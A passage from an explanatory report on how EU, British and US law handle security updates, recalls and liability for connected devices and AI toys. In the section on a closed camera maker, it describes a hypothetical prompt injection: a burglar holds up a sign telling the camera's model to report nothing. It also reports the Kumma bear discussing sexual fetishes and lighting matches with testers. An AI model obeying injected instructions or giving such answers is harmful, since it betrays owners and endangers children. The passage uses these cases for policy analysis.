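Under the old rules, a maker could often escape liability by showing that the defect appeared after the sale. The new directive removes this defence if the defect comes from a missing security update that was within the maker's control. If the maker supplied the update and the owner did not install it, the maker is not liable on that ground.

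The directive does not itself require anyone to issue updates. It makes neglecting them more expensive, but only when someone can trace an injury to a particular product. A person whose website goes down because of 100,000 hacked cameras will struggle to claim, because the directive doesn't count lost business income alone as damage.

### Britain and the United States

Since April 2024, British law has banned shared factory passwords on most connected consumer products. Makers must also provide a contact for reporting flaws and publish how long they will supply security updates. The government can order a recall and fine a company up to £10 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. But the law sets no minimum support period, so a maker can lawfully promise only one year of updates.

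The United States has no general federal law that requires security updates for consumer devices. The Cyber Trust Mark, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved in 2024, is a voluntary label whose code shoppers can scan to see how long support will last. Its lead administrator, UL Solutions, withdrew in December 2025. California and Oregon have required reasonable security features since 2020, which for many devices means a unique password or one the owner must set at first use. That would have blocked logins from the Mirai botnet's list of 62 passwords, but neither state sets a support period.

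In March 2026, the FCC stopped approving new models of consumer router made abroad unless they receive an exemption on security grounds. People can keep the routers they own, and shops can go on selling models that the FCC had already approved. However, FCC rules restrict changes to equipment on its security list, and some software updates count as changes. The FCC therefore issued a waiver for updates that protect users, initially until 1 March 2027. The rules have not blocked security patches for routers already in use, but they could leave millions of routers unpatchable if the waiver lapsed.

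### Why car recalls reach their owners

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in the United States, nearly all it had sold there. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates car safety, had investigated crashes involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and was concerned that the system did not do enough to keep drivers paying attention. Tesla sent the cars new software over the air, so owners did not have to visit a garage. The update added more prominent warnings and extra checks on the driver.

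In April 2024, NHTSA opened a review of whether the recall had worked. Cars with the new software had continued to crash, and the agency's own tests had raised doubts. Owners had to switch on part of the remedy themselves and could easily switch it off. An update can therefore reach every device without fixing the problem, and the same could happen with language models. NHTSA noticed because it kept collecting crash reports after the recall, but no agency collects comparable reports about bad answers from phones or toys.

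Car recalls have other advantages. Each car has its own identification number, and state registration records link it to its current owner, even if it was bought second-hand. The manufacturer must repair safety defects free of charge for 15 years after the first sale, and filing for bankruptcy reorganisation does not end that duty. NHTSA can order a recall if the company refuses to start one. A cheap camera usually has no registered owner, and its maker may be impossible to find.

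### Approving a model's changes in advance

A medical device maker that needs new regulatory approval for every change may put off improving its model. Since 2022, US law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a plan for future changes together with the device.

Suppose a company sells software that checks photographs for skin cancer. Its plan would describe the changes the company expects to make, such as retraining the model on more pictures of dark skin. It would also explain how the company will collect the pictures, retrain and test the model, and release the update. The new version might have to find at least 92% of cancers without raising more false alarms than the old one. The company would also assess the risks of each change and how it will control them. If a new version stays within the plan and passes the tests, the company can release it without asking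 the FDA again. A change outside the plan, such as detecting a different disease, may need a new application.

Such a plan could suit the fall detectors discussed earlier, whose maker would want to correct missed falls quickly without making the detector worse in other ways. But a plan permits only the changes it describes and doesn't require the company to make them, and nobody can write a detailed plan for a flaw they haven't thought of. A separate US law does require makers of connected medical devices to show, before sale, how they will find and patch security flaws. The system also depends on expert reviewers and on companies that can afford the tests, and both would be hard to find for every talking toy.

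### Cayla and Kumma

In February 2017, Germany's telecommunications regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, banned a talking doll called My Friend Cayla and told parents to destroy it. Anyone nearby could connect to the doll over Bluetooth without a password, then listen to the child or speak through the toy. German law forbids owning a transmitter disguised as an everyday object, so the ban also applied to dolls already in homes. The regulator could stop sales, but it relied on parents to get rid of the dolls and said it did not plan to take action against them.

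Kumma, a teddy bear made by FoloToy, used OpenAI's GPT-4o over the internet. In November 2025, the US consumer group PIRG reported that the bear had talked to its testers about sexual fetishes and explained how to light matches. OpenAI suspended FoloToy's access within days, which did not require locating the bears. FoloToy also stopped selling the toy, but resumed sales later that month after what it described as a safety review.

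Cayla used online services too, but its dangerous flaw was in the doll's own Bluetooth connection, which no change to a server could fix. Kumma's flaw was in the answers it gave from a model that OpenAI controlled. If FoloToy had put an open-weight model inside the bear, no outside company could have switched the model off, and protecting children would have depended on parents hearing about the problem and taking the bear away.

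The Kumma case also shows how much depends on the provider choosing to act. OpenAI acted under its terms of use, not on a regulator's order, and only after outside testers had published their findings. A toy maker that loses one supplier can still connect its toys to another company's model.

### A flawed camera whose maker has closed

Suppose a company based outside the EU sells 100,000 cameras in the EU in 2028. Each has a small open-weight model that detects strangers in the picture and warns the owner. The company closes in 2030. A year later, researchers find that the model follows written instructions in the picture, so a burglar can hold up a sign telling it to report nothing.

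The cameras should have support until at least 2033, but the company required to provide it no longer exists. The table shows the others' duties under EU law.

| Party | Duty | What it can achieve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maker | Warn the authorities and users before it closes | Nothing once it has closed |
| Importer | Tell the authorities and users that the maker has closed, and correct, withdraw or recall cameras that break the rules | Can offer refunds, but probably can't sign an update |
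| Shop that used the maker's brand | Stop selling the camera and make sure that someone takes corrective action | Can contact customers whose details it has |
| Shop that used its own brand | The full duties of a maker, including patches | May lack the code and signing key |
| Developer of the free model | Usually no duty to repair the camera | Can publish a better model, which nobody can install |
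| Authorities | Enforce the rules and warn the public | Can order a recall if a responsible company remains |
| Owner | None | Can disconnect or replace the camera |

The importer is the company most likely to provide a remedy. Refunding €30 per camera would cost it up to €3 million, which might force a small importer to close as well. Because the maker was outside the EU, someone injured because of the flaw could claim compensation from the importer under the new liability rules. The importer might argue that nobody could have discovered such a flaw in 2028, but researchers knew about prompt injection long before then. If no solvent company is left, a member state may compensate victims from a public scheme, though the directive does not require it to have one.

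If the company had sold the same cameras in 2026, nobody would have been legally required to provide five years of patches. In Britain, the promised support period might already have ended. An American owner could try to sue the shop under state law, but would have no federal right to an update.

None of these laws makes the company prepare for its own closure. The EU could require makers of long-lived devices to leave their code, signing keys and money for repairs with a trustee. A deposit of €2 per camera would raise €200,000 here, perhaps enough for about a year of basic maintenance. The trustee would become an attractive target for thieves, so it would need to divide the keys among several people.

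### Who should bear the cost

Manufacturers object that long support will make cheap devices more expensive. In the earlier invented example, a company made $5 on each of 100,000 cameras and spent $150,000 a year on support. Five years of support would cost $750,000, or $7.50 per camera, so the company would have to raise the price by at least $2.50 to break even. Some buyers would go without a camera or order one from a foreign seller who ignores the rules.

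Without the law, much of the cost falls on people who never bought the camera. A higher price at least shows the buyer what it costs to keep the camera safe. The objection about foreign sellers is stronger, because a law that only honest companies obey would push customers towards the worst devices. Customs checks and action against online marketplaces therefore matter as much as the length of the support period.

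Small companies have a better case. A firm that sells a million cameras could spread the same $750,000 over ten times as many customers, at 75 cents each. The EU promises small firms help with reporting and doesn't fine them for missing the 24-hour deadline, but they still owe five years of patches. They could share the expense by buying software from a specialist that maintains it for many brands. Ten small companies with 100,000 cameras each would then pay about 75 cents per camera, if one team could support them all, but a single flaw would affect all ten brands.

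Open-source developers fear liability for products they have never seen. Someone who publishes a free model cannot know that a camera company will use it, and a duty to support every copy would probably end most free releases. The EU puts the duty on the company that sells the camera, which must check the components it chooses and repair their flaws. This seems fair, although a small camera maker may not be able to retrain a model and might have to add a filter instead.

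Sokhansanj proposes legal "safe harbors" that protect responsible developers of local AI from liability. This protection would be easier to justify if it depended on what the developer did before release, such as testing how easily someone could retrain the model for harm. A promise to repair the model after release would be a much weaker justification.
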